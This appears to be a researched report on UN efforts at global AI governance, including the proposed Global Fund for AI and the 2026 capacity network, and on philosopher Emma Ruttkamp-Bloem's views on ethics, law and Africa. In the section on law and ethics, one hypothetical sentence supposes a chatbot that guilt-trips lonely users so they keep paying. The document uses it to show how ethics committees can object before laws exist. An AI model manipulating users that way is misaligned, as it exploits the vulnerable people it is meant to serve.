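In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the advisory body's proposal into account, as the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records. They did not agree to create the fund. Guterres replied in July 2025 with a proposal for a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. It would concentrate on the least-equipped countries and help a group of them reach a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models within two to four years. Over the same period, the advisory body's yearly estimate would total $0.7 billion to $4 billion, so the two plans are roughly the same size.

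Most of the money would come from governments and philanthropies. Guterres also suggested that large technology companies donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions. He cited the precedent of a charge on airline tickets, which has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but his scheme would rely on donations instead of a tax. According to the advisory body's final report, the private sector had given the Joint SDG Fund, an existing UN development fund, only $83,155 since 2017.

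Guterres was still calling for the fund in February 2026, 17 months after the final report, when he told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion (UN News, *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all*, 2026). No later record of a launch or a pledge has turned up.

Some countries may get money from outside the proposed global fund. UNDP (2026), the UN's development agency, reported in October that it was working with the African Development Bank to move their "AI 10 Billion Initiative" for Africa from launch to delivery. The initiative cannot replace a global fund because it covers only one region. Guterres estimated in his report that even if one large African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries in other regions might still receive nothing from recent financing announcements.

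The capacity network has made more progress. Its members launched it in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue opened. HIIG (2026), a Berlin research institute and the network's first German member, counted participants from more than 20 countries. Fudan University in Shanghai counted 19 countries and organisations in *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). Fudan's list of signatories at the launch included the African Union and institutions from Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya and Senegal, but not South Africa.

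Accounts also differ on who led the work. Fudan credits its own AI governance centre and institutions from Senegal, India and other countries. The Saudi newspaper Okaz traces the network to two Saudi bodies and Kenya. Several governments evidently want credit for the network, which may help it last.

The network plans to develop courses and widen access to open computing and data, much as the advisory body had suggested. None of the launch announcements gives a budget, and the members had expected the global fund to support the network. Without that money, the centres can still teach and exchange knowledge, which is fairly cheap, but providing computing power will be much harder. Mehdi Snene of the UN's digital office told Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) that the network was a starting point and could not fill "every governance gap".

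The data framework is harder to trace. The network's work on open data could make more data available, but it would not settle who may use training data, on what terms, or how companies should disclose its sources.

### Seats on the panel and at the Dialogue

Southern countries have gained more in representation than in resources. The General Assembly appoints the scientific panel's 40 experts, and the African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American groups together hold 141 of its 193 votes. They had no comparable power over the seven initiatives the advisory body counted.

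Attendance at the Geneva Dialogue was also far broader. Only 75 UN members belonged to any of those initiatives, so at least 88 of the 163 national delegations must have come from countries that belonged to none. Attendance does not show how much these delegations influenced the discussion, and a small diplomatic mission can't follow AI policy as closely as a large ministry can.

Groups outside government also took part. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a session that the Initiative and an Indian law school's research centre held at the UN's Geneva headquarters immediately after the Dialogue. Many participants came from the "Global Majority", a term that overlaps with the Global South. The session built on submissions the organisers' network had made to the Dialogue.

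The panel's experts include Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria. One advocacy group had backed his colleague Ruttkamp-Bloem for a place on the panel.

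## What Ruttkamp-Bloem has said about governing AI

Only one direct comment by Ruttkamp-Bloem on the advisory body's work has turned up. It dates from April 2024, between the two reports, and concerns one of the interim report's five principles. Her other interviews and articles cover many of the same issues as the reports, but the most detailed date from 2021 or earlier, before the body existed. In them she asks for more than the reports later offered, especially legally binding rules and help that reaches people outside the cities.

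### Law as the baseline and ethics as the warning

In *Reflections on AI*, an interview by TUM IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, Ruttkamp-Bloem said that the UN advisory body's members had made international law "the bottom line for any kind of governance of AI" in their fifth principle. She accepted that human rights law can sometimes do what ethics cannot, because ethics is only soft law. The institute was a friendly interviewer, since it had helped found an African network on responsible AI in which she represents South Africa.

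But she thought people overlooked what ethics adds. She called it the enabler of responsible AI and "the first kind of flag" for violations of human rights. Before UNESCO adopted its Recommendation in November 2021, she had told the Rathenau Instituut that values are not legal norms but should guide the people who write them. Ethics can also change faster than international law, which matters when the technology moves quickly.

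A chatbot might learn to keep lonely users paying by making them feel guilty when they try to leave. There may be no law against this yet, but an ethics committee can object immediately, and legislators can later turn the objection into a rule. In Ruttkamp-Bloem's view, that rule would have to comply with human rights law, so ethics comes before new laws but doesn't override existing rights.

The weak point is turning ethical objections into rules. A company can publish ethical principles, set up a committee and then argue that it needs no regulation, a practice that critics call "ethics washing". Ruttkamp-Bloem insisted in Munich that ethics is a tool for human rights and no threat to them, but it can only serve that purpose if somebody with power acts on ethical warnings. The advisory body did not propose a separate channel for such warnings, and the nearest equivalent in its final report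 is the scientific panel's extra reports on new risks.

Ruttkamp-Bloem divides AI ethics into a "what", a "how" and a "why". The "what" is the principles and values, and the "how" is the technical response to them, such as testing an algorithm for bias. The "why" is human agency, people's ability to direct their own lives. For an algorithm that decides who gets a loan, the "what" might be fairness, and the "how" might be testing whether it rejects good borrowers from one group more often than from another. The "why" would be that an unfair refusal takes away someone's chance to start a business or buy a home.

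She believes the "why" gives people ethical entitlements, which place "positive duties" on governments and everyone else who develops or uses AI. These duties require them not only to refrain from harm but to act to ensure that AI doesn't threaten anyone's ability to reach a life of well-being. She did not say how far this goes, for example whether a company selling a medical app must check that it works in every country where it has customers. The final report's duty for advanced economies to help build AI capacity elsewhere is narrower.

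Ruttkamp-Bloem objects to principles that "hang somehow in the air". In Munich, she described AI ethics as continuing reasoning about where norms and values come from, "almost a meta ethics". (Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true.) One advantage of this approach is that people can reconsider what a principle requires when the technology changes. But a company cannot comply with a process of reflection, because it needs to know at any given moment what it may and may not do.

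She had tried to meet this difficulty in a February 2021 opinion article for the Mail & Guardian, *Artificial intelligence presents a moral dilemma*, which asked for regulation that was both legally enforceable and as dynamic as the ethics behind it. These demands conflict, because rules that keep changing are hard to obey. Legislators could ease the conflict by keeping the legal duty general and updating the technical tests more often. The advisory body's standards exchange might have helped with the tests, but its members did not propose such a legal duty.

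Ruttkamp-Bloem believes no discipline can do this reasoning alone. She told the Munich institute that it was unfair and irresponsible to expect engineers to explain structural bias, or how the AI business model supports "geopolitical power play". She also thinks philosophers and lawyers need to understand how the technology works. The advisory body likewise wanted experts from different disciplines on the scientific panel, but this view is common, so the overlap is not evidence that she influenced the body.

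### The case for global rules

Ruttkamp-Bloem gave the Munich institute several reasons for governing AI globally. Africa has the youngest population of any continent, and decisions made now will shape the world those people will live in, so she thinks the whole world should take part in those decisions. She also objected that people often take "leave no one behind" to be about poor people in the Global South. AI can harm people anywhere, so a single place without protection is a problem for everyone. In some cases, she said, international regulation is "all that some people will have to protect them".

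In her 2021 article, Ruttkamp-Bloem explained how a lack of protection in one place could affect others. Developers can sell an AI application anywhere, and large companies can move their business to countries with weaker rules. She called this "ethics dumping", a term that the European Commission coined and the philosopher Luciano Floridi applied to AI. She quoted the Ghanaian lawyer Teki Akuetteh Falconer, a data protection regulator, who could not call big technology companies to order because they were not registered in her country. The advisory body later shared this concern.

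This mechanism doesn't cover every case. If a government uses a biased system to decide who gets welfare payments, its own residents suffer, but people elsewhere may be no worse off. Outsiders would then have to act out of concern for those residents rather than for their own safety. Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument still applies, since she also appeals to the needs of people whom nobody else protects. But it becomes a moral argument, which will persuade fewer governments than one based on self-interest.

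Enforcement is a more serious problem. International rules mostly work through governments, so a person whose government ignores her rights would usually depend on that same government to apply a treaty protecting them. AI is often not covered by a treaty, and *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) finds that global work on AI and human rights has mostly produced non-binding recommendations and best practices. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) criticises the UNESCO Recommendation for not holding industry "meaningfully accountable".

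Ruttkamp-Bloem had already made much of this objection herself. In 2021 she wrote that "regulation should be armed with legal force", because companies could otherwise point to their in-house policies or move development to a more lenient country. None of the advisory body's seven recommendations has legal force, so its final report falls short of her 2021 standard, as does the UNESCO text whose drafting she chaired. She need not have changed her mind. In the same article she hoped that the UNESCO agreement would "pave the way", so she could have accepted a weaker text as a start while still wanting binding law.

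The best evidence for that approach is that governments take up soft law. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that several countries of the "Global Majority" have adopted UNESCO's principles. Latin American and Caribbean countries expressly aligned themselves with the principles in their Santiago Declaration. But a government that endorses a principle must still pass a law, fund a regulator and give injured people somewhere to complain before it protects anyone. The advisory body's recommendations did not provide that last step either, which leaves a large gap in protection for the people Ruttkamp-Bloem had in mind.

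Global rules also need some agreement about values. Ruttkamp-Bloem said in Munich that cultures can share a value, such as privacy, while expressing it differently. A collectivist tradition, which starts from the community, will interpret privacy differently from an individualist one, but people in both traditions can understand it and take it seriously. She warned against stressing cultural diversity so much that people stop understanding each other.

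A good objection to this is that two cultures may agree on the word "privacy" but disagree about what anyone should do. Suppose a health company wants a village's medical data, and the village council agrees but one family refuses. If privacy belongs mainly to individuals, the family can withhold its own data, but if it belongs partly to the community, the council may have a claim to decide. A global rule that only requires companies to respect privacy doesn't resolve this dispute, and a more precise rule has to favour one side.

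In 2021, Carman and Rosman, a philosopher and a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, warned against assuming that values are universal and wanted people from different backgrounds to help define the values that guide AI. Ruttkamp-Bloem would probably agree that people from different backgrounds should be involved, because she told the Rathenau Instituut that the UNESCO group had worked this way. It had drafted a value called "living in harmony" that drew on *ubuntu*, an African idea she summed up as "I am because we are". The draft also drew on Latin American and Asian ideas about living in harmony with nature.

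Member states adopted the value under the title "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Most governments could accept those words, but a reader would struggle to recognize *ubuntu* in them. Her approach works best when cultures need different ways of carrying out the same rule. If they want opposite outcomes, negotiators have to choose between them or write something vague. The advisory body largely avoided that choice by basing its principles on the UN Charter and human rights law, which states had already accepted, at least formally.

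### Africa's place in AI

In the Rathenau interview, Ruttkamp-Bloem said that the Global North treated Africa as "some kind of dumping ground". She said Africans supplied labour and data for AI but had no say in the standards for using it responsibly.

She used the self-driving car as her example of labour. For the software to learn, people have to label the pedestrians, buses and road signs in recordings of city traffic. She said that companies used workers in West Africa who lived in terrible conditions, earned almost nothing and would never have access to the cars. She named no company or country, which makes the example hard to check. The advisory body mentioned data labellers only in passing, and none of its recommendations would raise their pay.

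The reports come closer to her views on data. She complained that Africans mostly did not own the data they generated for companies such as Amazon, Google, Facebook and Uber. The members also criticised the data market and proposed data trusts. Trusts let people ask trustees to manage rights they already have over their data, so they are much less useful to people with no legal claim to what a foreign platform has collected about them. The members' framework would not have given those people such a claim.

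She also described a digital doctor app that a company introduced in Tanzania and sold as a solution to all kinds of medical problems. She said it was worthless at first because all its data came from the Global North, and that it took almost two years to become useful. The problem has continued since the advisory body ended. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) describes a July 2026 discussion held by the UN human rights office and other organisations. The speakers agreed that developers elsewhere still design most AI products that reach Africa, Asia and Latin America, without allowing for local laws and data.

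The fund and the capacity network would have tackled this mainly by helping local developers build alternatives. According to the University of Cape Town's *AI in Africa* (2025), only about 5% of Africans with AI skills have enough access to the resources needed for advanced research. The reports proposed less to address foreign sellers. None of the seven recommendations would require a company to test a medical app on Tanzanian patients before selling it to them, although the standards exchange might eventually have produced a standard regulators could use.

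The failed app also helps explain what Ruttkamp-Bloem means by trustworthiness. She told the Rathenau Instituut that Europeans mostly treat it as a property of the system, which should be robust, safe and accurate. She considers it "socio-technical", meaning it also depends on how people and the system interact, and she called respect for users its "flip side". Companies have to earn trust in each new context and keep earning it. Citizens may still feel unable to trust a system even if their government has met every technical requirement for fairness and accountability.

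People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, such as a fluent chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and distrust one that works well. If trustworthiness meant only that people felt trust, a company could achieve it by advertising. Ruttkamp-Bloem's definition largely avoids this problem by requiring companies to earn trust and respect users, but it then depends mostly on respect, and she doesn't say how anyone would measure respect. A laboratory can test accuracy once for many countries, but judging respect requires looking at how a particular clinic or police force uses the system. This would have been a hard case for the standards exchange, since even "fairness" had no agreed definition.

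When asked which of UNESCO's policy actions mattered most for Africa, she chose capacity building for AI ethics, adding that people cannot discuss the ethics of AI without knowing what AI is. She wanted to send "ambassadors" to talk to people in their own communities, including those without electricity who had never seen a mobile phone, because public awareness campaigns reach only the cities and miss the poorest people even there. She said that Rwanda had already done this successfully and that she and others were trying to introduce a similar programme in South Africa.

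The ambassadors were to use local examples, and she gave the example of Johannesburg's surveillance cameras. She wanted residents to ask what happened to the recordings, insist on an answer and learn what rights they had.

The advisory body also wanted more people to understand AI, but it designed its network mainly for people who already have some education and an internet connection. Online courses would not reach the villagers Ruttkamp-Bloem was worried about. An ambassador programme needs little computing power, but it needs many people who speak local languages and are willing to travel. The final report has no plan for finding or paying them.

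She was more satisfied with African representation in the UNESCO drafting group. She said earlier guidelines had come from the Global North with at most one African contributor, sometimes as a token. The advisory body also improved on this, with six members listed under African countries. But committee seats do not remove the obstacles she had described in her 2021 article. She wrote that African researchers had trouble getting visas and were missing from international networks, so others often overlooked their work.

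### How close is human-level AI?

In April 2024, the Munich institute asked Ruttkamp-Bloem what the biggest misconception about AI was. She said that many people thought human-level AI had already arrived or was very close, and that companies and universities felt compelled to take part. She called this "exceptionally dangerous". Her example was the claim that generative AI, which produces text and images, would transform African education for the better. She said that children in rural areas might not have access to it, and that those who did might get poor answers and have no teacher to help them judge what they read.

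AI has advanced a great deal since then. By December 2026 the leading models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The belief she called a misconception is therefore much harder to dismiss now, at least for work done on a computer.

Her worry about schools depends less on the forecast. Better models reduce part of that worry because they make fewer mistakes, but they don't help a child without an internet connection. A child without a teacher may also rely on a good model so much that she learns little. The advisory body shared Ruttkamp-Bloem's caution about the systems of 2024, but it also considered what governments should do if superintelligence appeared, which she did not discuss in the interview.

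### Since the advisory body finished

No public comment by her on the final report or the scientific panel was found, and there is less substantive material from these years than from 2021. In March 2025 she spoke for 53 minutes on The RegulatingAI Podcast's *UNESCO’s AI Ethics Framework Ft. Prof. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2025). The host asked about military AI, data sovereignty, the role of international organisations and whether Africa would write its own rules or rely on others such as the EU's. The published summary does not include her answers.

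On 15 July 2025, Ruttkamp-Bloem joined a public panel in Pretoria on whether the world needs a new bill of human rights for AI. The Centre for Human Rights at her university, which co-hosted the event, described her as chair of COMEST, so she evidently still held that post. The other speakers were law professors Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Jake Effoduh of Toronto.

Ayalew summarises their views jointly in *Pretoria Consultations*, writing that all three stressed power, knowledge, human interaction and ethics, both as ways to prevent violations and as foundations for the legitimacy of human rights. The point about ethics matches what Ruttkamp-Bloem had said in Munich, but the summary doesn't show which of the three made it or whether she wanted a new bill of rights.

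Participants in a closed meeting earlier that day spoke more frankly about enforcement. Some proposed a binding treaty. Others doubted that states would accept one and preferred declarations or guidelines, which could still carry moral and political weight. Several suggested using the duties in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights to hold technology companies to account. Another proposal was for a right to protect the mind from manipulation by AI. It resembles the "right not to be manipulated" that Ruttkamp-Bloem had mentioned in Munich, but the meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so the proposal cannot be attributed to her.

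More recently, 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, announced her as one of three keynote speakers at its conference *Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times*, in Wageningen from 4 to 6 November 2026.

The undated abstract of Ruttkamp-Bloem's talk *What gives the Ethics of AI its Bad Name?* contains her clearest reference to AI safety, the effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. She planned to suggest how to distinguish AI ethics from discussions of safety while still connecting the two, though the abstract does not explain how she would connect them. Unlike AlgorithmWatch, which had dismissed talk of existential threats, she saw a reason for people working on ethics and safety to talk to each other.
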